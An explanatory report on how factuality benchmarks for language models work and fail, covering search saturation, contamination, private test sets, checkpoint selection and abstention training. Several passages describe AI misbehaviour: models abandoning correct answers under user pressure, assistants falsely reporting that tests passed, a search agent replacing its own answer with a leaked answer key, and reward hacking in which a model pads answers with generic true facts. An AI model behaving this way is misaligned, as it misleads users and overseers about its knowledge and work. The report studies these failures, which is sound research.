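With search, GPT-5 in its thinking mode scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, according to Fan and colleagues. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so there is hardly any room left for improvement. Haas and colleagues found that search makes SimpleQA Verified nearly as easy. A precise question with one stable answer on a public page is easy to answer with search, because the model can enter the question, open a page and copy out a name or date.

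Finding one good page isn't enough for an open-ended task. If someone asks how survival analysis deals with patients who leave a study early, the model has to decide what to say, find support for each point and describe each source accurately. It can go wrong at any of these steps.

Short questions can be hard with search too, if the search results are bad. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages. Models such as GPT-4.1 get almost none of the hardest ones right. That score reflects the team's deliberate choice of such questions, but it shows that a short answer alone doesn't make a search task easy. SimpleQA avoids questions on which sources disagree, so it can't measure how a model handles disagreement.

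Even a good search test leaves out some of the difficulties of real work. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that journalists deal with messier material than FACTS does and work under time pressure.

### How an early mistake returns

A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message. Suppose its first answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, and the user, assuming the case is real, asks what the judge said about damages. The model's input now includes the invented citation and the user's question about it, and the easiest way to continue is to make up what the judge said.

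Hallucination rates on HalluHard rose in later turns of conversations about law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. They counted how many wrong references from the first answer to a research question reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

Models never repeated most of the wrong references, so something else may also be raising the rates. Follow-up questions tend to be more specific, and models know less about details. Programming conversations also became more specific, but their rates fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that a request to fix one function gives a model less opportunity to make things up than a request to build a whole program. To isolate the effect of the earlier mistake, testers would have to ask the same follow-up twice, once after a correct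 first answer and once after a wrong one. HalluHard can't do this because its follow-ups depend on what the model has already written.

### When the user insists on a wrong answer

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) came closer to such an experiment by editing the conversation after a model had made a mistake. They took 1,500 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and two similar sets, and kept those that a model answered correctly when the question was worded in two different ways. A scripted user then argued for a particular wrong answer for up to four turns, first contradicting the model and finally appealing to authority.

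Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, passed the two-wording check on 313 questions and then accepted the wrong answer on 300 of them. In 46 cases of this kind, the researchers asked the question once more. Given the full conversation, Llama got 16 right. When they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it got 42 right. Llama could still produce the right answer in most cases, but something in the conversation prevented it from doing so.

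Other models behaved differently. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the wrong answer on 62 of 67 questions, but gave the right one in all 62 cases when asked again in the same conversation. Six larger models that the team accessed through an online service accepted a wrong answer 87 times. They gave the right answer in 79 of those cases when asked again in the same conversation and in 75 when asked in a new one, so clearing the history does not help every model.

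A single-question test would miss most of this. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.2 3B passed the two-wording check on a similar number of questions (287 and 313), but Qwen gave way on 55% of those it passed and Llama on 96%. The two models' questions weren't the same, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Dutta and colleagues also tried twelve wordings of the user's objections and found that the results varied substantially. Spreading the pressure over several turns, rather than applying it all at the end, made Qwen 3.5 4B accept the wrong answer 27.3 percentage points more often.

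There was less evidence that the wording of the question mattered. In 47 cases where Llama had given way, it got 24 right when asked in the original words and 29 in new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But these questions had all passed an earlier check in two wordings, which removed the ones where phrasing was most likely to matter.

Two of the researchers audited 690 of the test questions, along with the paraphrases and wrong answers written for them, and only 457 passed. A rerun on 300 audited questions gave different percentages but the same broad pattern.

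Factuality suites usually ask each question in only one wording. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right in one wording and 50% in another, but only 40% in both. Then for one question in five, whether the model answers correctly depends on the wording, which neither 50% score would show. Reporting the share of questions the model gets right in every wording would show this, but it requires running the test several times.

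### The same questions every day

Public chatbots' answers can also change from one day to the next. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks and 22 questions, some about simple facts and others about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers marked the responses by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

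Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Most of the errors were of kinds that SimpleQA can't detect. Chatbots presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a few cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

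With only 22 questions, the test can't rank chatbots reliably (at 50% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 21 points). Repeating the questions daily doesn't change that, but it does show how much an answer depends on the day. A chatbot that is right six days a week on every question would have the same average as one that is always right on six questions out of seven and always wrong on the seventh. Users could catch a mistake by asking again the next day only with the first chatbot.

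### False reports of a model's own actions

A growing share of what models tell people is about their own work. A coding assistant may report that it ran the tests and they all passed, or a research assistant may report that it read six papers. If the report is false, it is a hallucination under the broad definition, because it presents a false statement as fact. Source-linked questions can't catch this kind of error, because no web page records what the assistant did.

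Testing a model's reports of its own actions would require a separate record of what happened. The developer would run the model in an environment that logs every command, every page opened and every result, and keep the log where the model can't change it. A grader could then check each claim about actions in the model's final report against the log, as claim-by-claim tests do with Wikipedia.

Suppose a project has 20 tests, and the model runs 12 of them and one fails. If the model reports "All tests pass", that is false. "I ran the tests and fixed the problems" is harder to grade, because it implies, without stating, that all 20 ran. "11 tests passed" is true but leaves out the failure and the eight tests that never ran. The grader would therefore need a list of what an honest report has to mention, much like the rubrics in FACTS Multimodal.

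The tasks would also have to go wrong fairly often. If every command works, a model that always reports success will always be right. Some tasks should include a broken tool, a missing file or an unreachable goal, so that the only accurate report is that the task failed. Others should be straightforward, or a model could score well by always reporting failure.

Such a log would have been useful in HalluHard. The grader can detect that a paper doesn't support a claim, but not whether the model misread the paper or never opened it. A developer would fix the first problem by improving how the model reads, and the second by giving it access to PDFs or training it not to cite papers it hasn't seen.

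Some of a model's reports about its own work would still be impossible to check. For example, a log can show that the model opened a page, but not that it "carefully considered" the contents.

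## Can a model score well because it has already met the questions?

Anyone can download SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and their answers. If these were in a model's training data, or the model finds them during the test, it may correctly answer questions it would otherwise have missed. Researchers call this contamination.

### Learning the fact or learning the test

A model may have learned that Michio Sugeno won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 by training on a web page that lists the winners, or on a copy of SimpleQA. If it has a search engine, it may also find a copy of SimpleQA while answering.

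A test of parametric knowledge is supposed to measure what a model remembers from pages such as a list of winners, so learning the answer from one isn't contamination. This is why FACTS Parametric relies on Wikipedia, as HalluLens (Bang et al.) does for its factual questions.

Developers use the few thousand questions in SimpleQA to estimate how accurately a model answers questions about millions of similar facts. A model that has learned from a copy of the test will also answer those questions correctly for users. But it learns nothing about other facts from the copy, so its score rises while its accuracy on everything else stays the same.

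### What a small leak does to a score

Suppose a model would get a share *a* of the questions right without help, a share *s* of the questions has leaked, and the model gets every leaked question right. Its score rises by

s × (1 − a)

If 216 of SimpleQA's questions (5%) leaked, a model that would have got half of them right anyway would gain 108 correct answers, and its score would rise from 50% to 52.5%. That 2.5-point gain is larger than SimpleQA's sampling error of about 1.5 points, and enough to change the order of two similar models.

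| Share leaked | Gain for a model at 30% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 points | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 14 | 10 | 2 |

These are upper limits, since a model won't retain everything in its training data. The gain is larger on a score that penalises wrong answers, such as AA-Omniscience's, because turning a wrong answer into a right one adds two points instead of one. A model with 50% right, 30% wrong and 20% unanswered scores 20, and a leak of 5% of the questions could raise that to 24.

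### Test questions in training text

Some test makers add a canary string to their files, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test in their training text and remove it. This works only if everyone who copies the test keeps the string. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that many copies on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, lacked the string. Some uploaders had removed it.

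The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public tracker, searches large collections of web text for material from 24 tests. In one open training collection, it found 28.4% of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and none of GPQA. The results also vary a lot with the date of the text. For the mathematics test GSM8K, the share was 0.7% in one 2025 snapshot of the web, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after.

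Some of these matches may be harmless. The tracker reports 40.1% for SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. Under its instructions, people who submit tests of this kind should search for the passage, not the question. If its own team did the same with SQuAD, a match may mean only that the training text included the Wikipedia article.

Leaked test questions don't always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found between 1% and 47% contamination across six multiple-choice tests. Models did significantly better on contaminated questions in ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

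Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this kind for SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric or AA-Omniscience. The tracker's 24 tests include neither SimpleQA nor FACTS. OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024, so its questions could be in the training data of any model trained since then. The best score has risen by about 28 points since the release, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that rise, if any, came from leaked questions.

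Some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. If a model repeatedly gives these answers when better sources agree on different ones, it may well have trained on the dataset. But it could also have trained on the mistaken web pages that the question writers used. The evidence is also limited, because only about 120 questions are faulty, and many of those are ambiguous rather than wrong.

### Finding the answers during the test

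In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to three web search agents from the company Perplexity and recorded every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a copy of SimpleQA on Hugging Face.

This happened on 43 to 52 questions, depending on the agent, or about 1% of the test. (The 3% in the paper's abstract also covers two harder tests.) Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got all of their contaminated questions right, about 7 points better than on the rest. The third agent, Sonar Deep Research, did only 1.3 points better. Han and colleagues don't consider the difference statistically significant because there were so few questions. It also adds very little to the total score, since 7 points on Sonar Pro's 52 questions is about four extra correct answers, or less than 0.1 points on the whole test.

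To check whether the contaminated questions were just easier, the team asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which suggests that the copies had helped. Even a drop of that size on SimpleQA's contaminated questions would have changed its total score by less than 0.2 points.

Leaks matter more on harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others. In one case it worked out its own answer, compared it with the one on Hugging Face, and gave the Hugging Face answer.

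The 1% for SimpleQA is probably an underestimate for these agents, because the check counted only Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. Scores also fell somewhat when the team limited the search to pages from before SimpleQA's release. Newer pages may have contained the test's answers, but the filter relied on incomplete date information and may have excluded ordinary pages updated since the release. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the 1% may not apply to them.

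In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers on any website. They used six sets of medical questions, many of which exam-preparation sites have copied, and had a language model judge whether a page gave away the answer. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, found leaked answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA and 3% in MedQA.

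On MedQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 8% just before it opened one of these pages to 90% just after. Part of this jump is artificial, since the researchers marked the agent wrong whenever it hadn't yet given an answer. But there are clear signs of copying. Some websites listed the options in a different order from the test, which at first led the agent to choose the wrong one.

The effect on total scores is smaller. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added roughly 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but this looks too high. It appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where the search results showed no sign of a test set (20.8%). The agent found the actual answers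 to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added two points at most, unless the detector missed others.

Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. These pages could add little to its score, because it could already answer 97% of the questions without search, compared with 99% with it. SimpleQA may now leave similarly little room for models with search to gain from finding the answers online, since GPT-5 gets about 95% of it right.

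### Blocking websites and checking the logs

A tester can block Hugging Face, but agents can still reach copies of the test on other websites. Blocking Hugging Face lowered the agents' overall SimpleQA scores only modestly, so most of what helped them was elsewhere. Some of that was surely legitimate evidence, and some may have been leaked answers.

Searching only trusted sources doesn't reliably prevent leakage either. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the 100 MedQA answers, but Wang and colleagues report a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed articles. It's debatable whether this is contamination, because finding the article that answers a medical question is what a good research assistant should do.

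Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same isolated collection of documents. That would make comparisons fairer, but the test would no longer measure how well a model performs on the open web. Han and colleagues suggest combining several filters with an automatic check for exact test questions in the retrieved pages. They also want developers to publish their search logs so that outsiders can look for leaks. They admit that published logs can spread test questions, and they put their own logs on Hugging Face.

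### Keeping questions private

FACTS keeps half of its memory questions (1,052) private, along with slightly more than half of its search and image questions. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis published only 10% of the original 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, choosing them so that models' results on this sample closely matched their results on the full set.

With a split like this, the tester can look for contamination by comparing a model's public and private scores. If only the public questions have leaked, the public score should be higher. Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the two for FACTS, so outsiders can't make this comparison. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of a leak. If leaks raised a model's public score by six points, its reported score would still rise by three.

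Publishing both scores would take Google almost no effort. Each half has 1,052 questions, so a gap of up to about four points could be due to chance. The comparison would therefore miss small leaks but catch large ones.

Private questions also don't stay entirely private, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers if the model runs only there. The developer doesn't receive the reference answers, but it could easily look up 1,052 of them. A contract can forbid this, and there's no evidence that any developer has done it, but outsiders can't check. Open-weight models avoid the problem because the tester can run them on its own computers.

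Companies that supply the graders may also receive the answers. The original AA-Omniscience grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which needed each question's reference answer to mark the response. OpenAI's GPT-5 had written the questions. Unless Artificial Analysis ran these models under terms that prevented storage, both companies could have kept answers that the public has never seen. FACTS Search also sends the models' queries to Brave, a search company, and those queries could reveal much of a private question.

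### Asking new questions

HalluLens generates new factual questions for each evaluation, so a developer can't train on them in advance, although it can train on similar ones. But two models tested on different days get different questions. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with reproducibility and say that scores should therefore vary little from one version of the test to the next. Nobody can check the questions by hand each time, so a faulty batch could change the scores even if the models stayed the same.

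AA-Omniscience's question-writing agent would also make it easy to add new questions, and Jackson and colleagues say the test can stay relevant through continuous updates. Dropping the easiest questions, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1, would remove some leaked questions, but also some that models had become able to answer because they had really improved.

A test can ask new questions about older facts. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions depend on information that first became public in 2025. This approach works well for testing memory, because a model has had time to learn the facts but can't have seen the questions.

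A test of search needs facts that the model couldn't have learned in training. BrowseComp, an OpenAI test from 2025, asks for information that is hard to find on the web. Yet MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of it without searching, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. The model may have learned the questions or just the pages behind them, and the score doesn't show which. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) therefore keeps adding questions about recent information. These questions go out of date as new models train on later text.

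People can also write new questions in the style of an old test and see whether models do worse on them. Han and colleagues cite GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, as evidence of contamination in many model families. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar check for SimpleQA. Team members wrote more than 100 questions about obscure facts in their own fields, such as how many goals Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League, and kept 39.

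OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 85.9% of these 39 questions correctly, far above o3's 49% on SimpleQA. That doesn't show that SimpleQA is free of leaks, because the team had used weaker models to filter out easy questions and ended up with an easier test than SimpleQA. The report gives a margin of ±1.5 points for both models, but this reflects only how much their scores varied over four runs. With so few questions, the sampling error is about ±11 points.

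To detect a leak that raises a score by 2.5 points, a tester would need about 3,000 questions in both the old set and the new one, and the two sets would have to be equally hard. The new questions also don't stay new for long. The FlagEval team notes that some of its text problems had been online for months before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

Rewording the old questions takes much less work. A model that has memorised a question word for word may fail when the wording changes. But models sometimes change their answers after a rewording even if nothing has leaked, so the tester should also reword some unpublished questions and compare the drops in score. Passing doesn't rule out a leak, since the model may have learned the fact from the leaked answer well enough to answer any version of the question.

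### When a test's owner competes on it

Google has the answers to every private FACTS question, and its own models ranked first and second in December 2025. Cheng and colleagues work at Google or at Kaggle, which Google owns. Kaggle runs every model, which ensures a common procedure but not outside supervision. In their paper, Cheng and colleagues thank the Gemini team for "support and model access" and don't describe any barrier between the people who train Gemini and the private questions.

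On the other hand, Google had outside annotators check the memory questions and published half of them, so competitors can look for errors or bias. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse than its predecessor at answering from documents, which would be odd if Google had trained it to do well on its own test.

Results on other companies' tests are better evidence. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by about 21 points on the FACTS memory questions and by almost as much on OpenAI's SimpleQA. If access to the private questions had given Gemini a large advantage, its lead should have been clearly wider on FACTS. But SimpleQA's public questions may have helped either model, so this comparison can't rule out an advantage of a few points. Gemini 3 Pro also scored highest on FlagEval's 39 questions, but that adds little because there are so few questions and the model took them only once.

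Google's lead on factual recall therefore looks real, and there's no sign that it misused the private questions. Google could make this easier to verify by letting an outside body control a new private set. OpenAI has the same conflict of interest with SimpleQA and less protection against contamination, because every question is public. Artificial Analysis avoids this conflict because it doesn't rank a model of its own, but it still has to send its private questions to the companies it ranks.

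## What happens when models are chosen or trained to raise the score?

Leaked questions can raise a score unintentionally, but developers also raise scores deliberately, by keeping whichever checkpoint does best on a suite or by using the suite's scores as a training signal. Both are reasonable uses of a test, but they risk running into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it.

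*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a metric can fail to track a goal when people optimize for the metric. Here, the goal might be a model that rarely misinforms people, and the metric might be its SimpleQA score.

- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest score also picks the luckiest noise. The checkpoint with the best score is probably a little worse than it looks.
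- Extremal: the metric follows the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among ordinary chatbots, the one with fewer wrong answers is usually more useful. A model with almost no wrong answers may be one that hardly answers.
- Causal: somebody raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who changes pupils' grades. Training a model on a copy of SimpleQA comes close to this.
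- Adversarial: somebody with different goals responds to the metric. A test maker wants to know which models are accurate, whereas a developer wants to come first on the leaderboard.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a metric too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. Factuality training has produced examples of both forms.

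### The luckiest of ten checkpoints

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that would all get 55% of questions right in the long run, tests each on 1,000 questions, and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, roughly half its 95% margin of error. The highest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winner will appear about 2.4 points better than it is, on average. With a hundred checkpoints, it would appear about 3.9 points better.

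The true figure is smaller, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions and share much of their luck. If any two checkpoints get different results on a share d of the n questions, the winner's expected advantage is roughly

1.54 × √(d / 2n)

This comes to 0.8 points if the models differ on 5% of 1,000 questions and 1.8 points if they differ on 27%. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run probably agree on most questions, so they should be nearer the lower figure, while ten models trained on different data would be nearer the higher one.

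Choosing the best score still makes sense when some checkpoints really are better. If their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of τ and the test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the noise in scores (σ) is 1.6 points and the spread in the models' true scores (τ) is 1 point, only 28% of the lead is real, compared with 78% if τ is 3 points. A suite is therefore good at choosing between very different models but poor at choosing between nearly identical ones, and developers often use it for the latter late in training.

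A developer can easily keep lucky results from inflating the published score of the model it chooses. It chooses the model using one set of questions, tests it on another set that played no part in the choice, and publishes the second score, which doesn't benefit from the luck that helped the model score highest on the first set.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Selection can only pick the highest-scoring model from those that already exist, whereas training can produce behaviour that none of them had. In reinforcement learning, the grader's marks can serve as the rewards.

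*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning marks into rewards. The binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The ternary reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience does.

Their algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Under the binary reward both get −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the ternary reward the abstention scores above average, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on questions like this. If most answers in a group are right, an abstention scores below average and becomes less likely.

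The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, averaged over four sets of questions that it answered from memory. The second row is for a model trained to reproduce reference answers, without reinforcement learning.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Copying reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
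| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward made the model guess whenever it would have abstained, as expected from how accuracy scores are calculated. Right answers rose by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2. The ternary reward reduced wrong answers by 32.6 points and right answers by only 1.1. Most users would call that an improvement, so training a model directly on a suite's scoring formula can make it better.

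Copying reference answers did the most damage. It taught the model to answer every question, including those it had no knowledge of, and it also got fewer right. Drilling on questions and answers doesn't even guarantee a better score. (When the model had retrieved documents to work from, the same drilling did raise accuracy, from 37.7% to 41.1%.)

On hard questions, the formula rewards models for leaving almost everything unanswered. MuSiQue asks questions that take several steps to answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B initially got 7.9% of them right from memory and 76.7% wrong, for a score of −68.8. The best score on this set, −0.7, came from a version trained to answer "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. It left 96.5% of MuSiQue unanswered and got 1.4% right.

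The model's score rose by 68 points, although it lost more than four fifths of its right answers. The higher score may be fair, since a model that is wrong ten times as often as it is right should probably decline to answer. But a developer who saw only the score might think the model had become better at these questions. A program that refused to answer any of them would have scored even higher.

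### Is the model better at knowing what it knows?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on a test and gets 90% of those right, so it answers 8% of all the questions wrong. If it withheld half its answers at random, that figure would fall to 4% without any improvement in the model's judgment.

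To fix this, they compare models at the same answer rate. They have the original model answer every question and measure its confidence in each answer. Then they discard its least confident answers until it has as many left as the model trained to abstain. For one of their confidence measures, they ask each question ten more times and check how far the answers agree in meaning.

Zhang and colleagues did this with three small open models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a third set called PopQA. Models that had learned to express uncertainty by copying examples, a method called R-Tuning, were wrong on 29.0% of the questions they answered. The original models with the confidence filter were wrong on only 23.6%, so on this measure the training had been worse than useless. Models that had trained with the ternary reward did better than the filter, at 26.9% against 31.3%. (The filter's two figures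 differ because each comparison uses a different answer rate.)

To find out where that advantage came from, they split the error rate into parts. Let r₀ be the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong and c the share that the trained model answers. Then the error rate among answered questions is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis × (1 − c)/c

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. A model that is good at identifying questions it can't answer correctly has a high G_dis.

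For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, c was 72.7% and r₀/c was about 54.7 points. The trained model cut 6.1 points from r₀/c by answering better and 32.4 by declining the right questions, leaving an error rate of 16.2%. The filter cut nothing through better answers and 32.6 points through declining, leaving 22.1%. Across all nine combinations of model and question set, G_dis averaged 84.3% for the trained models and 84.6% for the filter.

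So abstention training did improve these models, but mainly at answering questions. It added no information about their limits that a good confidence measure couldn't already extract. If a model with abstention training leads on a penalty score, the lead might therefore come from better answers, more abstentions or better-chosen abstentions, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Zhang and colleagues suggest training the model for accuracy alone and using a separate filter to decide when it should abstain. When the filter was a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, this approach had an average error rate of 26.0%, slightly below the 26.9% for the ternary reward. Developers can also change the filter's threshold without retraining the model. But accuracy training often made a model's own confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, especially for Llama,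 so developers have to refit the classifier after training.

### The penalty is a poor control knob

In theory, a developer can control how cautious a model is by choosing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models at three values of r. The table shows how many TriviaQA questions two of these models answered.

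| Reward for abstaining | Should answer when chance of being right exceeds | Qwen2.5 7B answered | Llama 3.1 8B answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% | 91.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% | 90.1% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 72.7% | 92.4% |

The models' behavior hardly changed when the threshold tripled. Llama even answered slightly more questions when the reward for abstaining was highest. In another experiment with Qwen, the answer rate stayed near 100% at a reward of −1, dropped sharply at −0.9 and then changed little.

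The models didn't learn to do what an ideal model would do under the penalty, which suggests that choosing the right penalty may not be enough to produce the right amount of caution. However, these are small models, and other training methods might work better.

### Practising with the test's own instructions

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence taught a large model to abstain. The team used a language model to write short factual questions from public web pages, then checked each answer against its page. A reviewing model then looked for questions whose answers depend on a particular source, product or date, such as the number of calories in a product, and changed those answers to "I don't know".

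To create training examples, the team had a model answer each question four times, using AA-Omniscience's instructions on abstaining. The team kept the correct answers and abstentions and discarded the rest. It also reports results on AA-Omniscience, among other tests.

The later reinforcement learning used half answerable questions and half that called for abstention. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0.25 and a wrong answer 0. On the others, an abstention earned 1 and any answer earned 0, even the one on the source page. If s is the model's estimate of the chance that a question belongs to the answerable half, answering pays when its chance of being right on an answerable question exceeds

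0.25 + (1 − s)/s

When the model is sure that a question is answerable, a 25% chance of being right is enough to justify answering. When it is 80% sure, it needs a 50% chance of being right if the question is answerable, and when it is less than about 57% sure, it should never answer. The reward therefore depends mostly on whether the model recognises the kind of question that the reviewing model rejected.

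The table shows the largest model's results at each stage of training. The figures for wrong answers are calculated by assuming that "non-hallucination" in *K2-Horizon* means 1 minus Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate.

| Stage | Right | Non-hallucination | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 15.1% | 65% |
| After training on instructions and abstention | 23.8% | 20.8% | 60% |
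| After merging with four other specialist models | 24.5% | 34.9% | 49% |
| Final model | 23.0% | 74.7% | 19% |

Right answers minus wrong ones rose from about −41 to about +4 without any gain in accuracy. The model gave fewer wrong answers but no more right ones, so the final result is better evidence that it declined to answer more often than of the "strong factual grounding" the K2 Team sees in it.

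Abstaining is still useful if the model does it because it is unsure. But the model may have learned to abstain when it sees AA-Omniscience's instructions, and the published results don't settle which. The abstention rewards came with a small improvement. The largest improvement came during a final round of supervised training on a mixture of data, and the team didn't separate the effects of its parts. Running the same questions with differently worded instructions would be a simple check.

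The team guarded against this problem when it trained the model to use a search engine. It varied the tool names and prompt wording so that the model wouldn't depend on one fixed form. Varying the abstention instructions in the same way would make the AA-Omniscience result easier to trust.

A model that has learned to decline questions about products and current policies may do so even when it knows the answer, or could give a useful one with a date attached. This is also a problem, and AA-Omniscience isn't built to measure it.

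### Long answers: saying less, then saying too much

Long answers offer more ways to raise a score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B using VeriScore, a grader that searches the web for evidence on each claim. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, so they ran many of its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

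The natural score is precision, the share of claims that the search results support. An answer with one true sentence scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty, so a model can easily score well by saying less. In a first round of training, the model wrote ten answers to each question and learned from the one with the highest precision. Its precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell by a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5.

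FACTS Grounding's check for vague answers stops only the worst cases. As a different precaution, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model only on pairs of better and worse answers whose lengths were within about 10% of each other. The more accurate answer tends to be shorter, so the model would otherwise learn to be brief.

For reinforcement learning, they built a reward with three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

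F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is roughly precision, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. λ and μ weight the last two terms. The researchers trained models with different combinations and used GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, to compare their answers with the original model's.

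| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

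A developer who looked only at precision and supported claims would choose the model trained with rewards for precision and detail. It has the highest precision and gives far more correct facts than the original model, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had padded them with true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

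An early version of the model showed how this works. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A claim-by-claim grader finds almost no errors in such an answer.

This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't want. It is also the clearest demonstration of gaming in these experiments, because the researchers measured the harm separately and found its cause in the answers. It fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of the law because the answers got worse as the score went up.

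The model trained on precision alone gave more supported claims than the original, although such training is usually expected to produce fewer. The "+ 1" in the formula's denominator may be the reason. It is there to prevent division by zero, but it also means that an answer with one correct claim scores only 0.5, while one with nine scores 0.9. This can keep a model from getting a high score by making very few claims.

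Some of the differences between rows may be due to chance. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which seems too little to explain such a large change in behaviour. The table doesn't give margins of error or results from repeated training runs.

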